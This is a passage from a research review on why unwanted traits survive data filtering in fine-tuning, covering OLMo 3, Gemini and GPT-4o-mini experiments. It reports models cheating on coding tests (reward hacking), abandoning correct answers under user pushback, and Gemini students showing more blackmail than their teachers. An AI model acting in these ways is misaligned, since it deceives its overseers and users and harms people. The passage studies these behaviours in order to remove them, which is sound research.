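Shah and Farquhar (2026) list both Gemini reports among their team's published work in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, but the reports are informal updates, and the second describes its results as preliminary. The deletion experiments covered two traits, one student model and one set of prompts. Neither these experiments nor the OLMo study tested instruction following.

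### Why a filtered behaviour can return

One explanation is that mild traces of the behaviour pass the filter. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* shows how this can happen. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test case and told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat by writing code for that case. They kept only honest solutions, removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The fine-tuned model cheated more than the original on similar problems.

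The reasoning before those solutions still contained traces of the instruction. Half of the passages mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers did not train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, so they could not measure how much the traces mattered. Still, the traces are a good reason to apply a rubric to the reasoning as well as the final answer.

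This explanation is harder to apply to OLMo 3, where the judge looked for indirect signs and still did no better than random removal. The signs may have been too faint for it to detect. The Gemini results are also inconclusive, because Google DeepMind could not tell whether mild examples or a broader change in character brought the deleted traits back.

The student may also inherit the trait from its teacher through answers that look harmless. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. They found no explicit examples of this behaviour in the roughly 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect.

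The choice of teachers mattered much more. In one part of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. Training on this part produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

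The Gemini experiments support inheritance in SFT more directly, because students tended to score higher on a trait when their teachers did. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. The results can't depend on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated data because it shares its teacher's initial parameters. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters.

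Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that OLMo 3 had already learned an assistant's character before SFT. SFT would then mostly bring out that character, and almost any examples of an assistant at work would be enough. Their strongest evidence is that a model fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides of an argument, although coding problems give it little reason to do either. OLMo's mid-training data had also included Tülu 3, a source of much of the later SFT data.

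Other tests show that this can't be the whole explanation. Rosser and Lee cut off answers by the official SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validation of feelings, so SFT had apparently taught those two. Filtering removed refusal but not validation. When Rosser and Lee started from a version of the model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation, but some of the models that showed the behaviours less were also worse assistants.

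The Gemini results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. If all three traits belonged to a single Gemini character, changing the teacher should have affected them similarly, but negative emotion hardly changed. An existing character seems to best explain most of the OLMo habits, while the teacher's answers seem to best explain Gemini's date confusion. Both causes could contribute to the same habit.

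### Deleting answers or replacing them

Deleting examples is most promising when particular examples openly show the behaviour and the remaining data does not encourage it. This is true of refusal in OLMo 3 and of a case in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), where OLMo 2 had learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In the pairs that the probe ranked highest, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

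Deleting the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, without lowering the score on IFEval. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Removing every pair with answers from the four worst of the 20 source models reduced harmful answers by 84%. These figures come from preference training, so they may not carry over to SFT, which has no rejected answer to swap in. The closest equivalent to swapping is to have another model write a new answer.

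Replacement makes more sense when the habit is part of the teacher's general style, or when the student needs to learn what to do instead. To stop the praise in answers about the sky, the developer could have another teacher answer the prompts whose answers contain it. A judge would check that the new answers omit the praise and still meet each prompt's own requirements. Deleting the praise from the old answers takes less effort, but the experiment with bold text suggests that removing a visible mark is not always enough. The developer could also train on reasons, as in the Anthropic experiments.

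The new teacher can introduce its own habits, so the developer should measure its behaviour before using its answers. Its style may also be harder for the student to predict, which was associated with lower science scores in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments on explanations. Replacing only the flagged answers limits both risks, and in the Gemini experiments this required only a few hundred new answers out of 10,000.

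Before replacing answers at scale, a developer can compare five small training runs: one on the original data, one without the flagged examples, one with the flagged answers replaced, and two controls that delete or replace the same number of examples at random. The same new teacher should write the replacements in both runs that use them, because its answers could weaken the unwanted behaviour whichever examples they replace. Each model also needs a test of general ability, since a model that has learned less from fine-tuning can seem to have lost the behaviour.
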